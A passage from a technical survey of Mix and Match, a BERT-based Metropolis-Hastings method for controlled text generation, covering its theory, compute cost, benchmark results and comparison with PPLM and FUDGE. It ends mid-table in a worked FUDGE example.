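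Contradictions of this kind are possible because a masked language model makes more predictions than it takes to determine a joint distribution. For two positions and two possible tokens, three numbers determine the joint distribution, since the probabilities of the four pairs sum to 1. An autoregressive model specifies exactly three: the probability that the first token is a, and the probability that the second is a after each possible first token. A masked language model specifies four, because it predicts each position given either value of the other. These four are consistent with a joint distribution only if they satisfy an extra equation. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) gives the general count. With a vocabulary of size $V$ and a text of $L$ tokens, a joint distribution has $V^L-1$ free numbers, while the single-gap predictions have $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$,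 which is nearly $L$ times as many when the vocabulary is large.

Young and colleagues also measured the contradictions in RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and better training. They used sets of four word pairs in context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" at the start of a sentence about pets. Eight conditional probabilities connect the four pairs, and if the model is consistent, any seven of them determine the eighth. Across 7,431 such sets, the calculated probability and the model's actual one typically differed by a factor of about 2.2. The larger RoBERTa was only slightly more consistent than the smaller one. They call their method of collecting the pairs "somewhat unprincipled", so the exact factor may not carry over to other text, but rounding error is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

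It is less clear whether this harms the generated text. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) defends a version of the simple method that picks a random position at every step and accepts whatever BERT draws. The defense relies on a theorem that such a chain settles on a single distribution. In the two-token example, that distribution gives the 74.5% result. By the same theorem, the distribution approaches that of real text as the model's predictions improve.

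This simple method and the Metropolis-Hastings sampler of Goyal and colleagues were each used to generate 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens. Word frequencies in the simple method's sentences were closer to those in BERT's training text, with a rank correlation of 0.75, against 0.48 for the Metropolis-Hastings sampler. The simple method was also faster because it doesn't compute energies.

Goyal and colleagues had found the opposite. Their sentences ranged from 15 to 45 tokens, and accepting every proposal produced text with a GPT-2 perplexity of about 296, compared with 125 for Metropolis-Hastings. The uncorrected samples were mostly strings of unrelated words and punctuation, and they got worse as the chains ran longer. Differences in sentence length and in how quality was measured may explain some of the disagreement. Matching the word frequencies of a corpus tests variety as well as fluency,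 so a sampler that produces only safe sentences would do poorly on it.

For Mix and Match, the dispute affects only the choice of fluency score. The method would need an acceptance test even if BERT were perfectly consistent, because a sentiment classifier can't influence a chain that accepts everything BERT proposes.

The same problem has returned with diffusion language models, which start from a text of masks and fill in tokens over several rounds. *DUEL* (2026), a paper on measuring the probabilities that such models give to text, notes that one trained network produces different distributions depending on the policy for choosing which masks to fill first. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, proves that the conflicts would vanish if a model learned the true probabilities of its training data for every pattern of masks. Real models do not, and Kim treats exact agreement as a special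 case that ordinary training gives no reason to expect.

Kim also points out that adding the same constant to all the logits at a position changes none of the model's predictions, even if the constant depends on the surrounding words. BERT's training therefore doesn't determine this constant, but the constant affects the fluency energy in Mix and Match, which sums raw logits. As a result, two models with identical predictions could define different target distributions. An energy based on log-probabilities avoids this problem, but in the experiments of Goyal and colleagues it produced worse free text, with a perplexity of about 184 against 125 for logits. The acceptance rule guarantees samples from the distribution defined by the chosen energy, even if that energy describes English badly.

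### What a few sweeps can deliver

Detailed balance keeps a chain at the target distribution once it is there. To get there from any starting text, the chain must also be able to reach every other text and must not be locked into a fixed cycle. It can reach every text because BERT gives every token a nonzero probability, and it avoids a fixed cycle because it can stay in place. The distribution of the current draft therefore approaches the target as the number of steps grows without limit, whatever the first draft was.

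None of this says how many steps are enough. The usual measure is the mixing time, which *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* defines as

$$t_{\text{mix}}(\varepsilon)=\inf\Big\{t:\;\sup_{X} d_{\text{TV}}(P_X^t,\pi)\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Here $P_X^t$ is the distribution after $t$ steps from the starting text $X$. The distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. The mixing time is the number of steps after which even the worst starting text has almost no influence on the distribution.

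For text, this number can be enormous. Karan and Du warn that it can grow exponentially if the start or the proposals are poor, and that long texts make the problem worse. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) repeats the warning and calls applying Metropolis-Hastings directly to large language models infeasible, partly because each proposal requires generating a full text again. According to *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026), the difficulty is greatest when the target has several separate peaks, because a chain can stay near one of them.

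Mireshghallah and colleagues do not report testing whether their chains had converged. Evidence from BERT without a classifier suggests that 5 to 15 sweeps are few. Goyal and colleagues ran 100 sweeps to generate free text, and only about one step in ten changed a token. At that rate, 15 sweeps over 18 free positions (270 proposals) would produce about 27 changes, or one and a half per position. Eight sweeps over a ten-token review would produce about eight changes, with some tokens changed more than once. The rate in Mix and Match may well be lower, since the classifier and the comparison with the source can also cause proposals to be rejected.

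Yamakoshi and colleagues were far more cautious. They discarded the first 1,000 sweeps of every chain and then kept only one sentence in every 500 sweeps, although their chains began to mix quickly. They cite a theoretical estimate that chains like theirs need about $n\log n$ steps for a text of $n$ tokens, or about 64 steps for the 21-token sentences in their convergence test. But some chains had repeated the same sentence for 5,000 sweeps, often because no single word could change without spoiling a fixed phrase. To free such chains, the researchers added a small chance of resetting the sentence to all masks.

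With a classifier weight as large as 40, the setting for prompted sentiment, the sampler in the worked step still accepts "wonderful" with certainty, but it would accept a proposed return to "terrible" only about once in $10^{67}$ attempts. It is also unlikely to accept smaller drops in the classifier's confidence. The next table gives the acceptance probability for a change that lowers this confidence from 0.95, assuming that fluency stays the same and that BERT considers both words equally likely.

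| Confidence after the change | Weight 1 | Weight 40 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 99% | 65% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 53% | $7\times10^{-12}$ | $10^{-28}$ |

At weight 1, the chain can move from one positive sentence to another through neutral ones. At weights of 40 and 100, it hardly ever can, so a short chain behaves more like a search for a good text than like a sampler. It accepts changes that raise the classifier's confidence and rejects nearly all that lower it. Once confidence is high, the chain varies the wording only where this barely lowers it. The chain is right to reject a return to "terrible", since that sentence is extremely improbable under the target distribution. But it may also fail to reach a better sentence if every route there passes through a worse one. Each step changes at most one token, a restriction that Forristal and colleagues later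 relaxed.

The search also depends on which words BERT proposes. In the example, BERT gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.05. If the rest of the sentence stays the same, the chance that BERT proposes it at least once is about 34% in 8 sweeps and 54% in 15. Other positive words improve the odds, but a sentence can remain negative because BERT doesn't propose a suitable one in time. The same acceptance rule works quickly when the proposals already resemble the target. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses it to correct the choice of one token at a time in a diffusion language model, with proposals that already include most of the information in the target. BERT's proposals in Mix and Match contain no information about the desired attribute, so they resemble the target less as the classifier weight increases.

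Stopping early helps with rewriting because the chain starts at the source sentence, and a short run tends to preserve more of the original wording than the Hamming term alone would. The number of sweeps, like the weights, can therefore change the balance between control and faithfulness.

More sweeps would bring the output closer to the target distribution, but they wouldn't necessarily improve the text. Goyal and colleagues found that rows of full stops have very low energy under both of their fluency scores. In translation experiments, they made their sampler search for low-energy texts by gradually sharpening the target distribution. The faster schedules produced translations with lower energy, but these overlapped less with the human translations.

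## What does each sentence cost to generate?

The sampler computes the energy of a whole draft for every change it considers, including the ones it rejects. For a text of $T$ tokens, the fluency score alone takes $T$ runs of BERT. One sweep considers about $T$ changes, so $S$ sweeps take on the order of $T^2S$ runs. By Goyal and colleagues' count, the simpler sampler that accepts everything BERT proposes needs only about $TS$ runs, a factor of $T$ fewer, because it never computes an energy.

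### Counting the runs

Generating a 20-token sentence that begins with "the movie" takes 15 sweeps, the number used for prompted sentiment. The two prompt tokens stay fixed, so there are 18 × 15 = 270 steps. Scoring fluency takes 270 × 20 = 5,400 runs of BERT, and the sentiment classifier runs 270 times. A left-to-right language model generates the same sentence in about 20 runs, one per token.

The figure of 5,400 runs assumes that the sampler reuses two results. First, it stores the energy of the current draft, which it has already scored. The algorithm in Goyal and colleagues' paper instead computes the energy of both the current draft and the proposed one at every step, which would take about 10,800 runs. Second, the run that produces the proposal also supplies one of the 20 fluency terms, because hiding a position leaves the same text whichever token was there.

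A third way to save computation is to skip scoring when BERT proposes the token already in place, since the draft doesn't change. In Goyal and colleagues' translation experiments, the sampler accepted about 90% of proposals, but only 11 to 13% of steps changed the text. The model had therefore proposed the existing token in nearly 80% of steps, and skipping the scoring there would remove most of the work. Fewer steps can be skipped in free generation, because the context leaves more choice and the sampler rejects many new proposals. In their free generation, one step in ten changed a token, and at that rate each change takes about 200 BERT runs.

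Attribute scorers take little compute by comparison. Scoring fluency accounts for 95% of the runs in this example, and a second classifier of BERT's size would add only 270 more. BERTScore uses a model about three times as large as BERT, but it needs only about one run per step. The $T^2$ comes from how BERT scores fluency, not from the Metropolis-Hastings rule. An autoregressive model can score a finished text in one run, which returns the probability of every token given the ones before it.

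### What batching saves

Counting runs overstates the wait, because a GPU can process the 20 masked copies of a draft together. With full batching, each step takes one round of computation to get the proposal and another to score it, so the example needs 540 rounds, compared with about 20 for left-to-right writing. Batching can't reduce this much further, since each step starts from the draft the previous step produced. Generating many sentences in parallel produces more sentences per hour but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them.

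Caching helps BERT less than it helps a left-to-right model. There, the internal results for earlier tokens don't depend on later ones, so the software stores them and processes only the newest token. In BERT, each token's internal results depend on all the other tokens, so changing one token makes the stored results out of date. The 5,400 runs therefore process 108,000 tokens, while the left-to-right model processes about 20. BERT's smaller size makes up for a little of this difference, since it takes about 0.4 GB of memory, compared with 1.5 GB for GPT-2 medium.

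### Measured times

Mireshghallah and colleagues timed their own unoptimised code on texts of 20 tokens:

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| Mix and Match, from a prompt | 8 |
| Mix and Match, rewriting | 3 |
| PPLM | 16 |
| FUDGE | 0.4 |

Eight seconds for 270 steps is about 30 milliseconds per step. Rewriting is faster mainly because it uses fewer sweeps. Five sweeps over 20 tokens make 100 steps, which would take 3 seconds at the same rate, and eight sweeps would take nearly 5.

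PPLM is slow for a different reason. Before generating each token, it repeatedly adjusts the language model's internal state using gradients from a classifier, ten times per token in this comparison. FUDGE only uses a separate predictor as GPT-2 writes. Mix and Match was twice as fast as PPLM and 20 times slower than FUDGE, the two trained controllers. Mireshghallah and colleagues consider Mix and Match practical for offline use, when nobody is waiting for the text.

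Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) measured longer times in *BOLT*, where they ran the published Mix and Match scripts on a larger GPU, an RTX 8000, with a batch size of 20. Mix and Match produced 1.62 tokens per second across texts of 12, 20 and 50 tokens, or about 12 seconds for 20 tokens. Their own method, which keeps left-to-right generation and adjusts the language model's outputs over at most eight rounds, produced 13.79 tokens per second, or about 1.5 seconds for 20 tokens.

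The slowest figure, 165 seconds per sentence for Mix and Match, comes from *MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which tested controlling sentiment and topic together on a V100 GPU. PPLM took 41 seconds, and DExperts, which steers with extra language models trained for the purpose, took 0.64 seconds. Three methods that work in a previously learned, compressed representation of text took between 0.04 and 0.10 seconds.

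Longer texts might explain the twentyfold increase over the original 8 seconds, which a second classifier can't. PPLM's time should grow roughly in proportion to text length, and it rose by a factor of 2.5, which would fit an increase from 20 tokens to 50. At 50 tokens, Mix and Match needs almost seven times as many BERT runs as at 20, and each run processes a text 2.5 times as long, so the total work is about 17 times as much and would take some 130 seconds. This explains the increase only roughly, because the hardware and settings also differed.

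The same arithmetic gives the cost at other lengths, with a two-token prompt and 15 sweeps:

| Tokens | Steps | BERT runs for fluency | Tokens processed | Left-to-right runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 150 | 1,800 | 21,600 | about 12 |
| 20 | 270 | 5,400 | 108,000 | about 20 |
| 50 | 720 | 36,000 | 1.8 million | about 50 |
| 100 | 1,470 | 147,000 | 14.7 million | about 100 |

Increasing the length from 20 tokens to 100 multiplies the number of runs by 27 and the number of tokens processed by 136. The figure of 8 seconds per text is therefore a poor guide to how long a paragraph would take. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that 15 sweeps are as adequate for 100 tokens as for 20. Proposals that rewrite a whole sentence need far fewer steps, though each step takes more computation.

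### When training pays for itself

Training a controller costs time once, while Mix and Match costs extra time on every text. The controller has repaid its training after

$$N=\frac{\text{training time}}{\text{sampler's time per text}-\text{controller's time per text}}$$

texts. Suppose that a controller takes two GPU-hours to train and then writes as fast as FUDGE. It saves 7.6 seconds per text, so

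$$N=\frac{7{,}200}{8-0.4}\approx 950$$

The two hours are only an illustration, and a controller that took 20 hours to train would need about 9,500 texts. The formula also treats the two methods' texts as equally good. Under these assumptions, the total GPU time for a few jobs would be:

| Job | Mix and Match | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| 500 texts, one attribute | 1.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
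| 5,000 texts, one attribute | 11 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 5,000 texts, 100 attributes, one controller each | 11 hours | 201 hours |
| 1 million texts, one attribute | 2,222 hours | 113 hours |

The choice between sampling and training depends on the number of texts needed per attribute. A researcher who wants 50 sentences in each of 100 styles should sample, even though the total is large, while a company that filters the tone of every message it sends should train.

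Ding and colleagues list as a limitation that they must retrain their entire model to add any new attribute. But their model saves about 164 seconds per sentence over Mix and Match, so even if retraining took a full GPU-day, it would make up that time after about 525 sentences. TRACE needs only three seconds of training per attribute and would make up that time with the first text. At 20 tokens, PPLM is slower than Mix and Match, so it never makes up its training time. In Ding and colleagues' timings, PPLM is faster than Mix and Match, so it eventually would.

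The calculation favours Mix and Match by assuming that a suitable classifier already exists. If the user has to train one, and a FUDGE-style predictor takes about as long to train as a whole-text classifier, the FUDGE-style method takes less total time from the first text onward.

### The cost of finding the weights

Tuning can also use up the time saved by not training. Trying ten combinations of weights and generating 100 sentences with each takes 2.2 GPU-hours at 8 seconds a sentence, which is more than the training in the example. Trained controllers also have settings to tune, and Mireshghallah and colleagues tuned both PPLM and FUDGE for their comparison, but generating 1,000 trial sentences with FUDGE takes about seven minutes.

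Liu and colleagues describe careful tuning as a common problem of energy-based methods, including their own. The amount of tuning depends on whether the weights can be reused. Mix and Match used the same classifier weight for positive and negative prompted sentences, so switching between them required no retuning. It used different weights for formality than for sentiment, and a new attribute with a new classifier may need another search for weights.

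Sampling and tuning for the paper's experiments took 1,000 to 1,300 GPU-hours on RTX 2080 cards. At the reported speeds, generating the texts behind the published results once would take well under 100 of those hours. The rest went on repeated runs, abandoned settings and tuning, but the paper doesn't give a breakdown.

### Waiting and memory

Two methods with the same average time per sentence can differ in how long a user waits for the first word. A left-to-right model never revises a token, so it can display each one immediately. At FUDGE's speed, the first word appears after a small fraction of a second. Mix and Match may replace any word outside the prompt until the last sweep ends, so the user waits the full 8 seconds for a word that is sure to stay. An application could show the intermediate drafts, but the reader would see words change in no particular order. Once the masks are gone,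 each draft is a complete text, so a program that runs out of time can stop early and return the latest one, though it may lack the desired attribute.

Memory was not a problem in the original experiments. BERT and a classifier of the same size take about 0.8 GB, and adding the model that BERTScore uses brings the total to a little over 2 GB. Lorandi and Belz measured 1.5 GB for PPLM, more than 9 GB each for GeDi and DExperts, and 138 GB for Llama 2 70B.

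Total memory use grows with each neural scorer, however, because every step calls all of them, and they have to stay loaded to avoid very slow reloading. Ten more classifiers of BERT's size would add about 4 GB. Batching also needs working memory. The GPU holds 20 copies of a 20-token draft, or 100 copies of a 100-token draft, which is 25 times as many tokens. If the copies don't fit, the software has to split the batch, which adds rounds to each step.

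## How well did Mix and Match perform in its own tests?

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in 2022. Every system they compared it with needed training.

| Task | Test material | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with a given sentiment | 14 prompts, 560 texts at each of three lengths | PPLM |
| Writing on a given topic | 20 prompts and 7 topics, 140 texts | FUDGE |
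| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 1,000 Yelp sentences | VAE, UNMT |
| Changing formality | 1,051 sentences from GYAFC, a formality dataset | VAE, UNMT |
| Changing a character's agency | 549 story sentences | PowerTransformer |

PPLM and FUDGE steer GPT-2 as it generates text. The VAE (variational autoencoder) is a rewriting model trained from scratch on each pair of styles. UNMT is a translation system that treats the two styles as two languages. PowerTransformer is a paraphrasing model built for the agency task.

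The longest texts had 50 tokens, and most outputs were single sentences. The paper lists preventing toxic language as a use for controlled generation, but none of its experiments measured toxicity.

### Writing with a given sentiment

The prompts were short openings such as "the lake", "the president" and "once upon a time". For each prompt, both systems generated 20 positive and 20 negative texts at each length. Lower is better for perplexity and BERT energy.

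| Measure | System | 12 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External accuracy | Mix and Match | 65.1% | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| | PPLM | 58.0% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Internal accuracy | Mix and Match | 94.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| | PPLM | 71.7% | 74.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | Mix and Match | 264.1 | 167.2 | 122.3 |
| | PPLM | 113.1 | 61.1 | 29.0 |
| BERT energy | Mix and Match | −160.4 | −271.0 | −692.3 |
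| | PPLM | −137.1 | −237.1 | −606.1 |
| Raters found it more fluent | Mix and Match | 71.1% | 62.9% | 46.7% |
| | PPLM | 29.9% | 37.1% | 53.3% |

With two labels, random guessing would score 50%. On the external classifier, Mix and Match scored 15 to 19 points above that, and PPLM scored 8 to 11 points above it. With 560 texts from each method, a lead of seven or eight points is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the classifier gave the wrong label to about a third of the Mix and Match texts.

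PPLM can do better than this. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, reported an external accuracy of 64.4% for single samples and 78.8% when PPLM wrote several samples and kept the one its own classifier scored highest. The gain from ranking is large, although the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022 because the external classifiers were different.

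The 2022 comparison probably left out PPLM's ranking step. The PPLM command in the code that Mireshghallah and colleagues published generates 20 samples, the same number of texts the experiment used for each prompt and sentiment, which leaves no extra samples to choose from. Three of the command's settings differ from those in the paper, and all three would weaken PPLM's steering. It isn't clear which settings produced the published results. Leaving out ranking is defensible because it would have multiplied the 16 seconds PPLM took per text, but the experiment shows only that Mix and Match beat PPLM without ranking.

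### Why the two classifiers disagree

Mix and Match's internal accuracy was 25 to 30 points higher than its external accuracy. Part of this gap arises because the sampler keeps changes that raise the internal classifier's score, whether they make the text more positive or only trigger one of the classifier's mistakes. After 270 proposals, the surviving draft is more likely to trigger such a mistake than an ordinary sentence is.

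The two classifiers also disagree about text that neither of them guided. PPLM used its own classifier, and its texts scored 13 to 17 points higher on Mix and Match's internal classifier than on the external one. If the disagreement is about as large for Mix and Match texts, selection accounts for the other 12 to 16 points of the gap. This estimate is rough because the two systems write different kinds of sentences.

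The subject matter probably adds to the disagreement. Both classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews, but most of the prompts lead to sentences that aren't reviews. One text written to be negative was "the lake was not supposed to be navigable under any circumstances", which most readers would call neutral. When the method rewrote real Yelp sentences, the gap was only about 8 to 12 points.

Both classifiers are BERT models trained on Yelp data, so they may also share mistakes, which would not show up in the external score. Human judgements of sentiment would have helped, but the raters in 2022 only judged which sentence was more fluent. Dathathri and colleagues had also asked their raters about sentiment. For PPLM without ranking, those raters found the intended sentiment in 39.6% of texts, while the classifier found it in 64.4%.

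Liu and colleagues ran the missing check in 2023, using 15 prompts and the same three lengths. Their raters found the intended sentiment in only 33.9% of Mix and Match texts, while an external classifier found it in 85.0%. The same raters found it in 65.0% of the texts from MuCoLa and 56.7% of those from BOLT, so strictness alone doesn't explain the low score. A score can fall below 50% because a text can express no sentiment. One positive sample began well but became incoherent: "The chicken was exceptional. also on display were judge chambers, master of".

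That retest can't have been an exact repeat, because its external accuracy was almost 20 points higher than in 2022 and its average perplexity of 67 was well below the 2022 medians. Liu and colleagues were also testing a competing method of their own. Even so, a 51-point difference between classifier and raters on the same system is hard to dismiss, and the 2022 results contain no human evidence that could counter it.

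### Why the preference for its fluency fell with length

For each pair of texts, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the more fluent one, and the majority decided. The paper gives the total as 240 outputs. The percentages at 20 and 50 tokens are consistent with 240 pairs at each length. If so, Mix and Match won 151 pairs at 20 tokens and 112 at 50. The result at 50 tokens is compatible with a tie, but the fall from 151 to 112 is too large to attribute to chance.

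Mireshghallah and colleagues report the fall but don't test an explanation for it. One likely cause is how the texts end. PPLM generates text from left to right and stops at the length limit, even in the middle of a word. One of its samples ends "a great spot for swimming, diving and snorke". Mix and Match fills a fixed row of blanks, and BERT has information about where the row ends, so most of the published samples are whole sentences with a full stop. A missing ending spoils much of a 12-token text but affects only the last few words of a 50-token text, which may have complete sentences before them. Trimming both systems' texts to complete sentences would have tested this explanation.

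Mix and Match may also get worse as texts get longer. It made 15 sweeps at every length and changed one token at a time, so it had little chance to reorganise a long passage. The perplexities fit this explanation, although perplexity is not a neutral measure here. Mix and Match's median perplexity was 2.3 times PPLM's at 12 tokens and 4.2 times at 50.

### Fluency scores that depend on the scoring model

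PPLM had better GPT-2 perplexity at every length, and Mix and Match had better BERT energy. Each system did better on the measure based on the model it generates text with, which is GPT-2 for PPLM and BERT for Mix and Match. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out this bias and give it as their reason for using human raters. Mix and Match's sampler also searches for low BERT energy, which makes the bias worse. A good BERT energy, like a good internal accuracy, therefore mainly confirms that the search worked.

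He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, measured the bias directly. They fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and had each one continue the same kind of prompts. They then scored the results with the original GPT-2 models and with OPT, a model from another family:

| Scoring model | Small GPT-2's text | Medium GPT-2's text | Large GPT-2's text |
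|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 21.1 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Medium GPT-2 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 19.1 |
| Large GPT-2 | 22.9 | 18.6 | 15.0 |
| OPT | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.2 |

OPT gave the best perplexity to the large model's text, as expected. But the small and medium GPT-2 models each gave the best perplexity to text from their own fine-tuned version. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found the same tendency in scores based on several other models, including BART, T5 and GPT-3. Dathathri and colleagues had tried to limit the problem by scoring PPLM's text with the first GPT instead of GPT-2.

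But the bias in this table is fairly small. The small GPT-2 model gave its own text a perplexity about 13% lower than it gave the large model's text, whereas PPLM's perplexity was less than half that of Mix and Match. The bias may affect BERT's text more than text from another GPT-2 model, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. PPLM's usual settings also restrict each choice to the ten most probable tokens, which lowers perplexity whether or not the text is good.

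Even nonsense can get a low score on either kind of measure. He et al. made texts by stringing together common four-token phrases at random. When they used only the ten most common phrases, GPT-2 gave these texts a perplexity of 4.5, against 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs. RoBERTa, a masked model like BERT, also gave them a better score than the real text, 1.1 against 3.0. PPLM's perplexity of 29 at 50 tokens could therefore partly reflect repetition. The raters' votes are better evidence of fluency than either automatic score, despite the problem with the endings.

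### Writing on a given topic

For this task, the energy included a reward for each word from FUDGE's list for the topic (such as space, religion or law). Each system generated one 20-token text for every combination of prompt and topic.

| Measure | FUDGE | Mix and Match |
|---|---|---|
| Topic score | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| Grammaticality | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 104.8 | 110.2 |
| Distinct words | 0.54 | 0.57 |
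| Raters found it more fluent | 36.5% | 63.5% |

The topic score measures how often topic words appear. GPT-2 without any control scored 0.23, so both systems had a strong effect. FUDGE stayed closer to the topic, while Mix and Match's texts were more fluent, according to the raters and a grammar classifier, and slightly more varied.

Counting topic words is a weak test of whether a text is on topic. Yang and Klein decided against measuring success by how often a model used the supplied words, since it can do well by just repeating them. Instead, they counted related words from a second list that the system had not seen, and also asked people which text was more on topic. The 2022 paper doesn't make clear which list its score used, and its raters didn't judge topic. One Mix and Match text on space contains the right word but has nothing to do with astronomy, as it describes a "performance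 space" that is "packed with classical music".

The fluency result also depends on how strongly FUDGE was steering. Its main setting is roughly the number of topic words that a text should contain. Yang and Klein set it to 4 for texts of 80 tokens, while Mireshghallah and colleagues set it to 10 for texts of 20 tokens. In Yang and Klein's test, FUDGE had a lower topic score, 0.59, but its grammaticality score of 0.79 was higher than either system's in 2022. The FUDGE samples from 2022 also often stop in mid-sentence. With weaker steering and complete sentences, FUDGE might have lost some of its lead on topic but would probably have received more votes for fluency.

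### Reversing the sentiment of reviews

On the Yelp reviews, the two Hamming weights discussed earlier compare with the trained systems as follows:

| System | External accuracy | GPT-2 perplexity | Tokens changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 85.6% | 169.5 | 5.8 | 100 |
| VAE | 79.8% | 200.6 | 4.2 | 18.7 |
| UNMT | 80.2% | 171.8 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Mix and Match, Hamming weight 25 | 90.0% | 163.5 | 2.8 | 15.8 |
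| Mix and Match, Hamming weight 50 | 82.8% | 191.5 | 1.8 | 19.7 |

At a weight of 25, Mix and Match led on accuracy by almost ten points and had the best perplexity, but its BLEU was the lowest of the four automatic results. At 50, it had the highest BLEU, but its accuracy lead fell to less than three points, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 sentences.

The higher BLEU is weak evidence of better rewriting, since BLEU also rewards copying and this setting changed the fewest tokens.

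The accuracy of 90.0% is higher than that of the human rewrites, but it doesn't show that the method outperformed people. A person can reverse a review's sentiment in a way that the classifier misses, while the sampler favors words that get a strong response from a very similar classifier. The comparison with the VAE and UNMT also tests more than the method of control, because Mix and Match starts with a pretrained BERT, while the VAE is trained only on the review data.

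### Changing formality

Formality was harder because a formal sentence often needs a different structure. The external classifier's results are very uneven:

| System | Accuracy, to informal | Accuracy, to formal | GPT-2 perplexity | Tokens changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 100% | 9.4% | 118.1 | 7.7 | 100 |
| VAE | 100% | 3.3% | 122.8 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| UNMT | 99.8% | 7.6% | 143.8 | 11.9 | 14.2 |
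| Mix and Match, less weight on similarity | 96.7% | 23.1% | 206.3 | 5.2 | 17.8 |
| Mix and Match, more weight on similarity | 94.3% | 19.0% | 194.4 | 2.5 | 27.7 |

Mix and Match made at most 23.1% of the informal sentences formal, the best result in the table for that direction. Formal sentences written by people scored only 9.4%, which suggests that the measurement failed. A classifier that called every text informal would score 0% for informal-to-formal rewriting and 100% for the reverse, and all five rows come close to that pattern.

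The classifier usually does better than this. Its developer, cointegrated, reports in *Model Card for roberta-base-formality* that it almost always ranks formal sentences above informal ones on test sentences from the same dataset. The most likely cause is capitalisation. According to the card for a later version, *roberta base formality ranker*, a model trained without altered copies of the texts relies too much on capital letters and punctuation. Mix and Match uses a version of BERT that produces only lower-case text. If the human rewrites were also in lower case, the classifier would have labelled most of them informal regardless of their wording.

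These scores therefore aren't a reliable measure of how well the method made text formal. The method does appear to be weak at this, since Forristal and colleagues later found a success rate of only 8% using a different classifier.

Mix and Match makes small edits, so it often left in place the emoticons and rows of asterisks found in the original sentences. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute its high perplexity to these symbols, which the VAE and UNMT drop because they write each sentence from scratch. Mix and Match also kept more of the original wording, which helped its BLEU score.

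### Changing a character's agency

In the last task, the system had to make a character more or less active, usually by changing a verb. Of the 549 sentences, 224 originally had a low-agency verb such as "wish". The lexicon score below is the share of sentences whose verbs have the target agency level according to a word list. BLEU here compares the output with the source, so a higher score means fewer changes.

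| System | Internal accuracy | Lexicon score | BLEU with source | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerTransformer | 64.8% | 69.2% | 60.3 | 210.8 |
| PowerTransformer, boosted | 77.2% | 85.0% | 57.5 | 247.2 |
| Mix and Match, classifier | 96.5% | 69.0% | 56.3 | 211.2 |
| Mix and Match, verb count | 23.1% | 86.0% | 35.3 | 231.6 |
| Mix and Match, both | 90.2% | 89.4% | 39.8 | 261.6 |

The boosted PowerTransformer makes verbs from the desired list more probable as it writes. Mix and Match did slightly better on the lexicon score when its energy included a count of the same verbs. With both scorers, it led by 4.4 points but changed more of the sentence and had a higher perplexity.

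The classifier and the lexicon-based verb count are supposed to measure the same attribute, but optimising one did little for the other. The version with only the classifier scored 96.5% on the classifier but did no better on the lexicon than the plain PowerTransformer. The version with only the verb count scored 86.0% on the lexicon and 23.1% on the classifier. Mireshghallah and colleagues present being able to include the measure one cares about in the energy as an advantage. It is one if the measure captures the attribute, but these results suggest that at least one of these two measures doesn't.

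Another variant could change only the verb that the dataset marks as the problem. With both scorers, it reached 77.3% on the lexicon, 12 points lower than when the sampler could change any word. Being able to change other words helped, even though the unrestricted sampler changed only 2.5 tokens per sentence on average.

No one rated the rewritten sentences in any of the three rewriting tasks, so the evidence that they kept their meaning comes from automatic measures. In the agency task, the average BERTScore between the rewritten sentences and their sources was between 0.93 and 0.96 for every version of Mix and Match. Yet in the paper's examples, "mary needed new shoes" became "mary got new shoes", which changes what happened, and "whitney is going to fail her test" became "whitney is set to get her test", which no longer makes clear what happens with the test.

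## How does it compare with trained controllers?

The Mix and Match paper compared its method with only two methods that steer a left-to-right language model, PPLM and FUDGE. Several others exist, and some are much stronger. All these methods have to guide the choice of each token before the text is finished, even though the attribute is a property of the whole text. They handle this in different ways, which determine what someone has to train.

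### Steering with a classifier

PPLM uses a small classifier that reads the language model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes for each token on the way to a prediction. Before each new token, PPLM shifts these states $H$ in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the attribute $a$:

$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

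Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how far the gradient is rescaled. After a few steps, the language model predicts the next token from $H+\Delta H$. To keep the text fluent, PPLM penalises large changes to the prediction and mixes the result with the original prediction. The classifier is tied to one language model, so Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had to retrain it for *DExperts* when they moved PPLM from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 large.

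FUDGE doesn't touch the hidden states. It multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by a predictor's estimate that the finished text will have the attribute:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;P(a\mid x_{\le t})$$

Suppose that the text so far is "the food was", the target is positive sentiment, and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Language model | Predictor, "will end up positive" | FUDGE |
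|---|---|---|---|
| served | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
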